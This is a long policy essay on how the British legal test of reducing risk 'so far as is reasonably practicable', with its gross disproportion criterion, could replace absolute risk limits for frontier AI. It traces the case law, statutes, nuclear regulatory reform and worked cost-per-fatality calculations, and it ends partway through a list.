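# Gross disproportion and reasonable practicability as alternatives to absolute AI risk limits

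## What does it mean to reduce a risk so far as is reasonably practicable?

"Reasonably practicable" is the central standard in British health and safety law. Anyone whose business creates a risk must keep reducing it until the money, time and trouble needed for the next safety measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Regulators call the person or organisation under this duty the "dutyholder", and lawyers call the money, time and trouble the "sacrifice". The duty sets no numerical limit on risk. It comes from old statutes on mines and factories and now applies to workplaces of every kind, from garages to nuclear power stations.

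Some writers on AI safety want to extend the standard to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nobody has settled how probable an AI catastrophe may be before a company must withhold a model, and borrowing a figure from an industry that already has one quickly raises problems.

### The trouble with borrowing a number

Officials deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost often use a value of preventing a fatality (VPF), the sum assigned to avoiding one statistical death. American agencies call it the value of a statistical life. *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, a Congressional Research Service report, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $50 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Environmental Protection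 Agency (EPA) warns that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

The sums vary among American agencies, from $5 million to $9.1 million according to Mother Jones (2011). The US consumer safety agency later doubled its figure while considering a rule on window cords, which caused about nine deaths a year. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that at the usual values those deaths would not have justified the cost of the rule.

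British bodies differ even in the monetary value they put on a year of healthy life. NICE (2026), which assesses medicines for the health service, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines length and quality of life. The old range was £20,000 to £30,000, and NICE expects the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. The health department uses £70,000 in its own appraisals (Regulatory Policy Committee, *How should government choose between different life saving policy options*, 2025). NICE can go as high as £300,000 for ultra-rare diseases, according to pharmaphorum's *A step forward, but not the finish line*.

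Limits on the risk itself are no easier to compare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. This is the upper of two boundaries that divide risks into three regions. Aviation's best-known standard is one in a billion per flight hour. Applying either figure to AI requires choosing a unit, and that choice largely determines how strict the limit is. If the limit were one catastrophe per billion conversations, a model that held a billion conversations a day could meet it and still cause, on average, one catastrophe a day.

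The reasons behind each of these figures are specific to drug budgets, reactors or aircraft. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) looked at how other industries set acceptable levels of risk and found no single approach that suits every case. Aviation's figure came from a long process of expert consensus, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out, but AI used in work such as emergency response and clinical triage has no consensus on acceptable failure rates and no accident record from which to derive them. The record for AI catastrophes is presumably even thinner.

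The AI rules that contain numbers mostly specify how severe a harm must be but not how probable it may be. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Companies have not set a probability limit either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 3% for defining its risk tolerance, and criticized words such as "acceptable" as vague and discretionary.

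*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers should argue that their systems are safe, gives another reason to want a test with no fixed number. Ordinary risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the harm is an existential catastrophe, its severity "would appear to be infinite", so even a negligible probability looks intolerable. The paper offers the British standard as a way to avoid this problem.

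The gross disproportion test seems to need a finite estimate of the harm, just as an absolute limit does. If the harm is treated as infinite, no finite sacrifice is ever grossly disproportionate to it, so the test would require every possible precaution, including not building the model. Unlike an absolute limit, though, the test doesn't require anyone to declare in advance what total risk is too high.

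### One example of each kind of rule

An absolute limit is a stated level of risk that nobody may exceed, whatever it costs to stay below it. A relative criterion judges a risk by comparison, for instance with the cost of reducing it. American nuclear plants have worked under both for decades. The dose limits are absolute: a plant that exposes a worker to more radiation than the limit allows is in breach. The principle known as ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") is relative: even below the limit, the plant must drive exposure down where it reasonably can. (ALARA is a cousin of the British test and not a copy, since it does not ask for gross disproportion.)

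In the summer of 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to scrap the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) but keep dose limits. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, Brumfiel (2026) quotes the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey, who calls the principle "a fair idea" but says that in practice it forced companies into ever stricter protection and left unclear what counts as reasonable. Frazin (2026) reports in *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power* that supporters of the change call limits alone less subjective. Frazin also quotes a concern that doses "could increase really all the way up to regulatory limits" without any penalty.

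Both complaints are fair. With a limit, a plant manager knows exactly how much risk is allowed but has no reason to reduce it further. ALARA provides that reason but does not make clear when the manager can stop.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

The British answer to "when to stop" got its classic wording from a legal case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the rock around it, in this case a fossilised tree. The road was only 400 yards long, and timber already supported about half of it. The state-owned National Coal Board had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident.

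Edwards's widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the case, describes this duty as absolute, except that the owner could escape liability by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

*The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing* (Gilles, 2002), a study of how English judges came to weigh the cost of precautions, gives the fullest account of the argument. The Board said that nothing had pointed to the hidden defect, and that guarding against such defects would mean propping every road in every mine, "an altogether impossible burden". The widow's lawyers replied that cost was irrelevant. They said the defence covered unforeseen accidents and interference by outsiders, and that evidence about the price of labour and timber was inadmissible.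 They also argued that if the court did count the cost of propping all those roads, it must also count all the miners whom the props would protect.

The trial judge found for the Board. In 1949 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision in the widow's favour, but on narrower ground than her lawyers had wanted, because all three judges accepted that disproportionate cost could be a defence. The Board failed to prove this defence. It had brought hardly any evidence on risk or cost, and its officials, in CASCAIDr's summary, had "never applied their minds" to whether they could reasonably support this road.

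Lord Justice Asquith set out the test that regulators still quote. He held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and must do so before the accident. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the risk is trivial compared with the sacrifice.

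The judges disagreed about which of the Board's roads to include when weighing the cost of precautions against the risk. Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died and saw no reason why the Board could not have secured its whole length. Tucker looked mainly at that part of that mine, but would have given some weight to everything else the Board had to do. He suggested that the Board could have defended itself with a plan for securing its roads in order of priority. Asquith thought the calculation should cover all the roads in the Board's mines, since nobody could predict where a glassy slant would turn up. He still ruled against the Board because its evidence was too thin on either basis. Later accounts simplify this disagreement. *So Far as is Reasonably Practicable*, a short account for safety practitioners, says the case was decided on the cost of securing the dangerous sections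 alone, which is roughly Singleton's view.

The widow's fallback argument was that if every road carries the same risk, propping all of them increases the cost and the protection in the same proportion, so the ratio between them does not change. The Board's case seemed strong because it compared the cost of propping every road with the chance of a single fall. Anyone who applies the test to an AI safeguard will be tempted to do the same, for example by comparing the cost of securing a whole range of models with the harm that one of them might do.

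Asquith took the weighing from Lord Atkin's opinion in *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), about a mineworker who put his hand into a machine while an engineer was testing it after a repair with the guard off. Atkin thought that, because the machine was open so briefly, the trouble and expense of any other protection was "so disproportionate" that the defence was made out. The trial judge had reached the opposite conclusion on the same facts, remarking that a couple of trestles or planks would have been enough. Atkin focused on how small the risk was and the trial judge on how cheap the remedy was, but neither gave any figures. Atkin wrote only "disproportionate", and Asquith added "gross". Courts have returned to the test since, including the UK Supreme Court in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011).

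### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

Some safety statutes imposed absolute duties. Others required precautions "so far as practicable", which, as Gilles explains, meant every feasible precaution whatever its cost. The mildest and most common qualification was "so far as is reasonably practicable", which Parliament used in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

Under section 2, every employer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of employees at work. Section 3 extends the duty to members of the public whom the business may put at risk. Section 6 covers those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work. It requires designers and manufacturers to do any research needed to discover the risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to remove or minimise them. Breach of these duties is a crime but gives injured people no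 right to sue. Even so, according to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*, the civil cases from before 1974, including a widow's claim for damages, still guide the meaning of the phrase in these criminal offences.

Section 40 of the Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done. This is unusual in criminal law, and in February 1975 a member of Parliament, Mr Skeet, asked the government to move the burden of proof to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused in a reply recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975). He explained that defendants would already have considered what means were practicable as part of their duty. A dutyholder who has done this should have something to show the court, but the Coal Board had nothing.

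The rule also means that the dutyholder's defence fails if the evidence is too poor to show whether another precaution was reasonably practicable. This may matter more than the wording of the test for frontier AI models, because their risks are so hard to measure.

The standard is abbreviated as SFAIRP ("so far as is reasonably practicable"), which follows the wording of the Act, or ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which risk specialists prefer. Both terms call for the same test. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats them as interchangeable except in formal legal documents.

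### From the courtroom to the inspector

HSE's inspectors start by presuming that the dutyholder will adopt the measure. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Under the British test, the dutyholder may still have to pay for a measure whose cost exceeds its benefit, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would rule out. How far the cost can exceed the benefit depends partly on how large the risk was to begin with. Tucker had already said in *Edwards* that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. HSE offers no formula for when disproportion becomes gross.

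Most cases involve no calculation. Inspectors compare what the dutyholder has done with relevant good practice, the established measures that HSE accepts as satisfying the law for a given hazard. Where good practice does not fully cover a hazard, as with a new technology (HSE's own example), the dutyholder must follow whatever good practice exists, ask what more would reduce the risk, and weigh each further measure from first principles. A formal cost-benefit analysis may help, but HSE does not accept it as the only argument. Some risk will remain, and HSE tells its staff that accidents will sometimes happen even where a dutyholder has done everything the law requires.

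The dutyholder has to consider both individual and societal risk in this weighing. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person comes to harm, usually over a year. For a worker in Great Britain, the annual risk of a fatal accident at work is below 1 in 100,000. Societal risk is the chance that a single event harms many people. Suppose 10,000 people each face a separate one-in-a-million chance of death this year, and another 10,000 live beside a plant that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all this year. Both groups have the same individual risk and the same expected number of deaths, 0.01 a year, but only the plant could kill all 10,000 in a single event. Most of the harm that people fear from frontier AI would likewise affect many people at once.

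In high-hazard industries, this reasoning is usually set out in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. Developers typically prepare one before a major decision, so it is a natural place for the computation Asquith wanted owners to make before an accident. "Safe enough" still needs a criterion, which could be a fixed limit just as easily as reasonable practicability.

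## Does British law really require the cost to be grossly disproportionate?

The word "gross" comes from Lord Justice Asquith's judgment in *Edwards* and does not appear in the Health and Safety at Work Act. HSE treats gross disproportion as the legal test. Judges have been less consistent, and a Supreme Court justice has rejected the test outright. In March 2026 the British government promised to settle the matter in legislation, but it has apparently not yet done so.

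The word "grossly" can decide whether a company has to act. Suppose a safeguard would cost £3 million and prevent harm that officials value at £1 million. The company has a good case for refusing if the cost need only be disproportionate, but it may well have to pay if the cost must be grossly disproportionate, particularly where the risk is serious. An AI law that borrowed "reasonably practicable" from Britain without defining it would leave companies and regulators to argue about which test applied.

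### Marshall v Gotham

Five years after *Edwards*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard *Marshall v Gotham* (1954). A man had died in a gypsum mine when the roof fell because of slickenside, a rare geological fault that leaves a smooth, slippery surface in the rock, much like the glassy slant that killed Edwards. This time the employer won. Lord Reid reasoned that the danger was very rare and that propping the roof would have been expensive, though not prohibitively so. He also thought the props would have given only partial protection and might have made the miners feel safer than they were.

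Under Lord Reid's version of the test, an employer must take any practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. He added that courts should not lightly call a precaution unreasonable when lives are at stake. Lord Oaksey asked whether the time, trouble and expense were "disproportionate to the risk involved". Neither formula contains the word "gross", although Reid's warning also tilts the balance towards safety by an unspecified amount.

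A decision of the House of Lords outranks one of the Court of Appeal, so from 1954 a lawyer could argue that plain disproportion was enough. In *Austin Rover v HM Inspector of Factories* (1990), a prosecution under the 1974 Act, Lord Goff again spoke only of weighing the likelihood of a risk against the means of removing it, including the cost. But the Lords had not rejected Asquith's wording, and it became widely used. Old Square Chambers, a set of barristers, still treated it as the classic statement of the test when writing about the next important case.

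### Baker v Quantum Clothing

That case was about noisy knitting machines. Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire factory for 30 years, starting in 1971, when she was 15. For the first 18 years, the noise averaged about 85 decibels over the working day. The trial judge found that it had caused her a slight hearing loss and played a small part in her tinnitus. Hers was one of seven test claims against four companies, and the only one in which he found that the work had damaged the claimant's hearing. He would have awarded her £5,000 if her employer had been liable.

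An official code of practice from 1972 said that workers should not be exposed to more than 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. Sound energy doubles with every 3 decibels, so the code allowed roughly three times the energy that reached Mrs Baker. But the Factories Act 1961 also required employers to make and keep every workplace safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and by the 1970s there was evidence that 85 decibels could harm some people.

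The trial judge held that the Act added little to the ordinary law of negligence and that an average employer who followed the code was not at fault until the late 1980s. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to the UK Supreme Court's later summary, the Court of Appeal reasoned that what is objectively safe cannot change with time and that the Act imposed a stricter duty than negligence did. It decided that Mrs Baker's employer should have acted by January 1978 and awarded her two-thirds of the £5,000.

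In April 2011 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. Lord Mance, with whom Lord Dyson and Lord Saville agreed, held that "safe" means safe by the general knowledge and standards of the time. Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. They thought that by 1976 employers had enough information to realise that noise below 90 decibels could damage the hearing of some of their workers.

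In paragraph 84 of the judgment, Mance called the *Edwards* requirement of gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, under which the employer must simply show that he did all that was reasonably practicable.

The decision probably did not depend on this remark. Under the Factories Act, a court had to ask whether the workplace was unsafe before it asked whether the employer could reasonably have done more. The majority found that the factory was safe by the standards of its day, so the claim failed and the court did not need to weigh cost against risk. Lawyers call such a remark *obiter*, meaning that later courts may follow it but need not. Cost was hardly at issue either, since the obvious remedy was to hand out ear protectors.

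Lawyers interpret the judgment differently. In *Factory fit*, O'Leary, who was one of Mrs Baker's barristers, reads it as requiring disproportion but not gross disproportion, with the burden of proof still on the employer. A conference speaker quoted by SHP Online, a trade publication for safety managers, tried to keep both tests by applying proportionality to civil claims and gross disproportion to criminal cases. This division is hard to justify, because the statutes use the same phrase and *Edwards* was itself a civil claim. If anything, one would expect courts to be more lenient when a conviction is at stake.

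HSE appears not to have changed its approach. In its guidance, it still tells inspectors to look for gross disproportion, and ministers were still describing the case law in those terms fifteen years after the judgment.

*Quantum* also shows how an official number can become the effective limit under a law that formally has none. In 1963 a government committee on noise advised against early legislation. It feared that too severe a standard would impose heavy and unnecessary costs, while a minimum standard would suggest that employers need only comply with it, even where quieter noise was also dangerous. The 1972 code was not a statutory limit, but the majority let average employers rely on its 90 decibel figure for well over a decade. An official threshold for AI risk could have the same effect, even in a voluntary code.

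### The European Commission's challenge

In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Commission challenged the British standard as too weak. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure the safety and health of workers "in every aspect related to the ...". It let member states excuse employers for harm caused by unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, or by exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided despite all due care, but it listed no exception for cost. The Commission argued that employers were therefore responsible for any harm outside these exceptions, and that Britain had added its own exception by qualifying the duty with "so far as is reasonably practicable".

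Britain replied that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that its own defence was narrow anyway because it required proof of gross disproportion.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case. It agreed that employers must ensure a safe working environment, but found nothing in the directive that made them liable for every accident regardless of fault. It also found that the list of permitted excuses did not imply such a rule. The Commission had also argued that the British phrase diluted the duty itself, but the court held that the Commission had not shown how.

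The Commission lost because it had not proved its case, so the judgment did not establish that the British duty is as protective as an absolute one. The government's defence is a little awkward in hindsight, because in 2007 it presented gross disproportion as a reason why the British duty was strict enough, and four years later Lord Mance said that the statute did not require gross disproportion. Britain has since left the European Union, so the directive no longer binds it.

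### Australia put the word in the statute

Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act of 2011, a text drafted for the states and territories to enact, avoids the British argument by defining the phrase. Every jurisdiction except Victoria has adopted it. Under section 18, "reasonably practicable" means what a person is reasonably able to do at a particular time, after weighing all the relevant matters. These include:

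- how likely the hazard or risk is to occur;
- how much harm might result;
- what the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and about ways of reducing it;
- whether suitable ways of reducing it are available;
- and, after all of this, what they cost, "including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk".

The order matters because a company has to assess the risk and the possible remedies before it may cite the cost of those remedies. The third item would be important for AI because a developer might otherwise benefit from never having looked for a danger.

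The Australian definition is slightly looser than Asquith's formula because, read literally, it makes gross disproportion a factor to weigh rather than a condition the company must meet. Australian prosecutors also have to prove that the defendant failed to do what was reasonably practicable, whereas a British defendant has to prove that it did. A company with hardly any evidence about a risk would therefore be in a better position in Australia, even though the Australian statute contains the word "gross" and the British one does not.

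### The Nuclear Regulatory Review

Pressure to drop the word "grossly" in Britain has come from the nuclear industry. In February 2025 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, announced a taskforce on nuclear regulation, and he later chose John Fingleton, an economist who used to run the Office of Fair Trading, to lead it. Britain had not completed a commercial reactor since 1995, and Starmer asked for "radical reforms" that would speed up construction without compromising safety. The final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), was published in November and makes 47 recommendations. In it, Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blames regulation for much of its decline. The report takes the government's commitment to nuclear power as given.

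Fingleton thinks that companies and regulators have come to focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". Recommendation 8 would use regulations under the 1974 Act to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". The decision would depend on six things: the nature of the hazard; its likelihood; the scale of the possible harm, including the number of people affected; the cost, time and difficulty of the measure; any relevant official guidance; and whether the measure might prevent a "desirable activity".

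Most of this resembles the Australian list without the word "gross". The clause about desirable activities is new, and its wording closely follows section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, which sets out what courts may consider in negligence claims. So the recommendation would move a criminal safety duty towards the ordinary civil standard of reasonable care. The trial judge in *Quantum* had treated the two standards as much the same under the older Factories Act.

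Fingleton's main legal argument is that the case law is inconsistent, and he reports that lawyers disagree about whether Mance's remark is binding. He is right about this, but two of his supporting claims are wrong. He presents plain disproportion as the "early" test and gross disproportion as a later one, but the sentence he quotes for the early test is Oaksey's from 1954, five years after *Edwards*. He also writes that gross disproportion "is not used internationally" and that Britain is an outlier. That may be true of nuclear regulators, but the Australian statute shows that it is wrong about safety law in general. New Zealand adopted nearly the same definition as Australia in 2015.

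The law firm Burges Salmon contributed to the proposal by submitting a test that Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, calls "substantively identical" to Recommendation 8. Nail says the recommendation gives effect to Mance's observation and expects it to have consequences well beyond the nuclear industry, which is plausible because the 1974 Act covers every employer in the country.

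### What the government promised

The UK government published its formal reply, *Building our nuclear nation*, on 13 March 2026. It notes that no statute defines "grossly disproportionate" and promises to define the term in legislation so that nuclear employers know what it means in practice. The government said it would consult by the summer and intended to finish before the end of 2026.

The document is unclear about whether the definition would keep the gross disproportion test. The main text contains a commitment to define "grossly disproportionate", which suggests that the test will survive. An annex instead contains a commitment to clarify "the legal definition of proportionality", while "having regard to" Fingleton's suggestions, which could mean that the test will not survive. The annex also rules out any option that reduces the protection of workers and the public. Minhinick, in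 *Building Our Nuclear Nation*, points out that the government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle but will not carry out all of them as proposed.

The scope also seems to have narrowed. Recommendation 8 was about the meaning of the Act in general, but ministers told Parliament only that they would clarify how proportionality applies "in nuclear", according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). If they keep to that, the same phrase in the Act could mean one thing for a reactor and another for a chemical plant.

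By early December 2026, there was no sign of a draft definition or a public consultation on one. Britain had changed its Prime Minister and Chancellor since March. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The think tank also found that some clarifications of "risk definitions" were more than 90 days late, though this may refer to Fingleton's separate proposal on tolerable risk. The whole programme is due by the end of 2027, subject to legislative timelines, according to *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

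The nuclear regulator consulted over the summer on new versions of the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December as the expected date for the final text. Inspectors could therefore have new principles before Parliament has settled what the underlying duty means.

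### Should Britain drop "gross"?

The best reason to change the law is that nobody should have to guess what a criminal statute requires. A company that reads both HSE's guidance and paragraph 84 of *Quantum* will get two different answers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts that industry and regulators have sometimes interpreted the duty in ways that led to disproportionate outcomes.

Fingleton also argues that delay causes harm that the present test leaves out. On his figures, burning gas to produce a terawatt-hour of electricity emits about 400,000 tonnes of carbon. One of the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point should produce about 12 terawatt-hours a year, so each year of delay could add about 4.8 million tonnes of emissions, besides the harm to health from air pollution. Regulators cannot take these harms into account in individual decisions. This is a serious argument,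 but it is about which consequences to count, and a test could count them all and still require gross disproportion.

The margin that "gross" provides is useful when estimates are poor. The dutyholder usually knows most about the hazard, estimates the risk and cost, and pays for any measure those estimates justify. Even an honest company may underestimate the risk or overestimate the cost. Moderate errors of this kind will often change the decision under a bare proportionality test, but not if the cost must exceed the benefit by a wide margin before the company can refuse a measure. The case for a margin should be stronger for frontier AI than for reactors, because the estimates are much worse.

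If dropping "gross" let operators refuse any measure that costs more than its benefit, it would also relax the test most for the most hazardous plants. Fingleton reports that, in nuclear practice, an operator at the upper risk boundary can refuse a measure only if it costs ten times as much as its benefit, while at the lower boundary the factor is already one, so "gross" adds nothing there.

The word "grossly" also probably does not cause much of the waste Fingleton describes. By his own account, most assessments of whether a risk is low enough are qualitative, and operators make little use of cost-benefit analysis. They often add a safety measure because they expect that to be easier than arguing with the regulator. A company that never compares costs with benefits is not misled by the ratio between them, and a list of six unweighted factors would give it little more confidence to refuse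 a measure.

This makes the government's promise to maintain the level of protection hard to reconcile with Recommendation 8. Removing "gross" reduces protection if the word now forces companies to adopt measures that they could otherwise refuse, and saves nothing directly if it doesn't. The reform could still save money without reducing the protection that the law requires if companies are doing more than even the gross disproportion test requires because they cannot tell how much is enough. Fingleton's evidence suggests that this is happening. But Parliament could also solve that problem by keeping the word and defining "grossly disproportionate" clearly.

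## How is a disproportion factor set and applied?

The law does not define "grossly", so engineers and inspectors who want to quantify disproportion use a ratio. They work out the cost of preventing a fatality (CPF), which is the net cost of a measure divided by the number of deaths it should prevent. They then divide this by the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). A result of 3 means the measure costs three times what officials think the added safety is worth. The dutyholder may refuse the measure only if the ratio is higher than some required value. People in the field use "disproportion factor" for both the calculated ratio and the required value.

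HSE has no algorithm for setting the disproportion factor and the courts have given no figure, so inspectors and companies rely on rules of thumb, most of which give a factor between 1 and 10.

### Good practice comes first

HSE settles the great majority of cases by relevant good practice, without any calculation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, that "good" means good enough to satisfy the duty, not the best anyone has achieved. ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved come first, followed by regulators' own guidance, then standards from other bodies, and finally an industry's unwritten habits.

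No statute obliges a dutyholder to follow relevant good practice, and it may do something else if that reduces the risk as much. But it may not use a cost-benefit calculation to justify doing less. If an established standard calls for a second shut-off valve, the builder of a new plant can't justify leaving it out by showing that the valve would cost fifteen times its benefit. The rule is less strict for existing plants. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the guidance for inspectors of major hazards such as chemical works, fitting a modern safeguard to existing equipment may be grossly disproportionate even if every new plant has one.

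For *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) interviewed inspectors and companies. They found that ONR very seldom expressed costs and benefits in money. The norm was that inspectors did not need to know the costs, and that a company would object if a demand went much too far.

HSE assumes that the people who established good practice weighed the costs, the technical difficulties and the remaining risk at the time. A frontier AI developer would have much less established practice to follow, so it would have to do more of this weighing itself.

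### Calculating the ratio

Where good practice gives no further guidance, the dutyholder lists every other measure that might reduce the risk, including partial measures and combinations. For each one, it estimates the expected deaths per year with and without the measure by multiplying the frequency of each possible accident by the number of people it would kill, then adding the results. The difference is the number of deaths the measure would prevent each year.

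Some measures shift risk from one group to another. HSE gives the example of a site that stores a dangerous chemical in drums instead of a large tank. This makes the neighbours safer but puts the workers who move the drums in more danger, so the assessor has to subtract that extra danger from the benefit.

The cost includes buying, installing and maintaining the measure, training people to use it, and any profit the dutyholder loses while the plant is shut. If the plant was going to shut anyway, only the extra time shut counts. The dutyholder must subtract any money the measure saves it, for instance by preventing damage to its own equipment. ONR does not consider whether the dutyholder can afford the measure, and holds large and small companies to the same standard.

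With annual figures, the calculation is:

CPF = (annual cost − annual savings) ÷ (expected deaths a year before − expected deaths a year after)

Disproportion factor = CPF ÷ VPF

UKOPA, the trade association for British pipeline operators, works through some invented cases in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). It uses a VPF of £2.5 million, assumes no savings, and counts life-changing injuries along with deaths.

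| Measure | Annual cost | Casualties prevented a year | CPF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban pipeline: more frequent patrols | £2,700 | 0.000264 | £10.2m | 4.1 |
| Suburban pipeline: protective slabs | £3,125 | 0.000364 | £8.6m | 3.4 |
| Rural pipeline: protective slabs | £9,375 | 0.000370 | £25.3m | 10.1 |
| Rural pipeline: thicker pipe | £25,000 | 0.000401 | £62.3m | 24.9 |

UKOPA recommends a required factor of 10. The operator may therefore refuse to replace the rural pipe, while the rural slabs are a borderline case. Both suburban measures fall well below 10, so the operator there has not yet done enough.

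Whether the operator must adopt both suburban measures depends on how it groups them. Suppose it lays the slabs first, and extra patrols would then remove 60% of the remaining risk, the same share they would have removed at the start. On their own, the patrols would now have a ratio of more than 20, and the operator could refuse them. But HSE wants dutyholders to compare every option and every combination with the same baseline risk. On that basis, slabs and patrols together would have a ratio of about 5.7, and the operator would have to adopt both. Grouping is stricter here because the slabs are such good value that they offset the poor value of the patrols. The judges in *Edwards* had a similar problem when they disagreed about which roads to count.

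An assessor can also run the calculation backwards to find the most that a dutyholder should have to spend. *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (Rushton, 2006), a talk by an HSE specialist inspector, gives the example of an accident that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill two people. Over a plant life of 20 years, eliminating it would save an average of 0.004 lives. At Rushton's £1.3 million per life, this is worth about £5,000, so with a factor of 10 the dutyholder should spend up to £50,000. This is a small sum for preventing two deaths, which may be why Rushton thought that a calculation supported perhaps one in ten plausible proposals.

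### What is the current value of preventing a fatality?

In 2001 HSE used a VPF of about £1 million, which it took from the transport department's method for appraising new roads. HSE's guidance for major-hazard inspectors still contains that figure. UKOPA got its £2.5 million by adjusting the 2001 figure for retail price inflation, and it tells operators to treat the result as a minimum.

HSE's own current figure is slightly lower. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* page, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About £1,694,000 of this is for the loss of life itself, and £570,000 is for financial costs such as lost output.

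The choice of figure matters because the VPF is the denominator. A company that still used £1 million would get ratios more than twice as high as one that used HSE's current figure, and would find it much easier to refuse a measure. Even the small difference between the two modern figures would raise the ratio for the rural slabs from 10.1 to 11.2.

The value may also depend on how people die. In 2006 Rushton doubled it for deaths from cancer.

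### Discounting

A dutyholder usually pays for a measure at the start and gets the benefit over decades. To compare the two, HSE follows the Treasury in reducing future sums by 3.5% for each year of delay, so £100 next year counts as about £97 today.

The effective discount rate for safety benefits is only 1.5%. HSE expects people to value safety more as they get richer, so it increases the VPF by about 2% a year, its forecast for the growth of income per head. This offsets most of the 3.5% discount rate. Both rates are lower for costs and benefits more than 30 years away.

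UKOPA's examples leave this step out. The rural slabs cost £375,000, which UKOPA simply divides by the pipeline's assumed life of 40 years. If the operator pays the whole sum at the start and discounts the safety benefits at 1.5%, the ratio rises from 10.1 to about 13.5, and the slabs are no longer a borderline case. If it discounted the benefits at the full 3.5%, the ratio would be about 19. (Both figures ignore the lower rates after year 30, which would reduce them a little.)

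Discounting can also make putting off an expensive job look cheaper. ONR typically rejects this as a reason to delay dismantling an old nuclear plant.

### Where the required factors come from

The best-known figures come from evidence that HSE gave to the 1987 Sizewell B inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. According to ONR, John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested them. The factor was up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it was about 2 when the risk was low and about 10 when it was high.

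HSE's major-hazard inspectors set the factor according to where a risk falls between the two boundaries in the British framework. For a member of the public, HSE regards an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper boundary is 1 in 1,000. Inspectors require a factor of at least 1, "and possibly at least 2", when a risk is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region. In between, they use their judgement.

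These figures are close to Locke's, but they do not distinguish workers from the public. For a worker whose risk is only just tolerable, the factor would seem to be at least 10 at a chemical works and no more than 3 at a nuclear plant.

The lower end of the range is also less settled than Fingleton's factor of one suggests. HSE tells its major-hazard inspectors that the disproportion must always be gross, and that a ratio of 2 may not really differ from 1 because the estimates are uncertain. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) likewise describes gross disproportion as a test for every level of risk, although it adds that regulators may apply boundaries in practice. An operator with a very low risk and a ratio of 1.5 might therefore still have to adopt the measure.

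Other bodies have simplified HSE's scale or replaced it:

- UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 at every level of risk, unless a company already has its own figure. This is stricter than HSE for low risks. Near the unacceptable region it may be too lenient, because HSE treats 10 as a minimum there.
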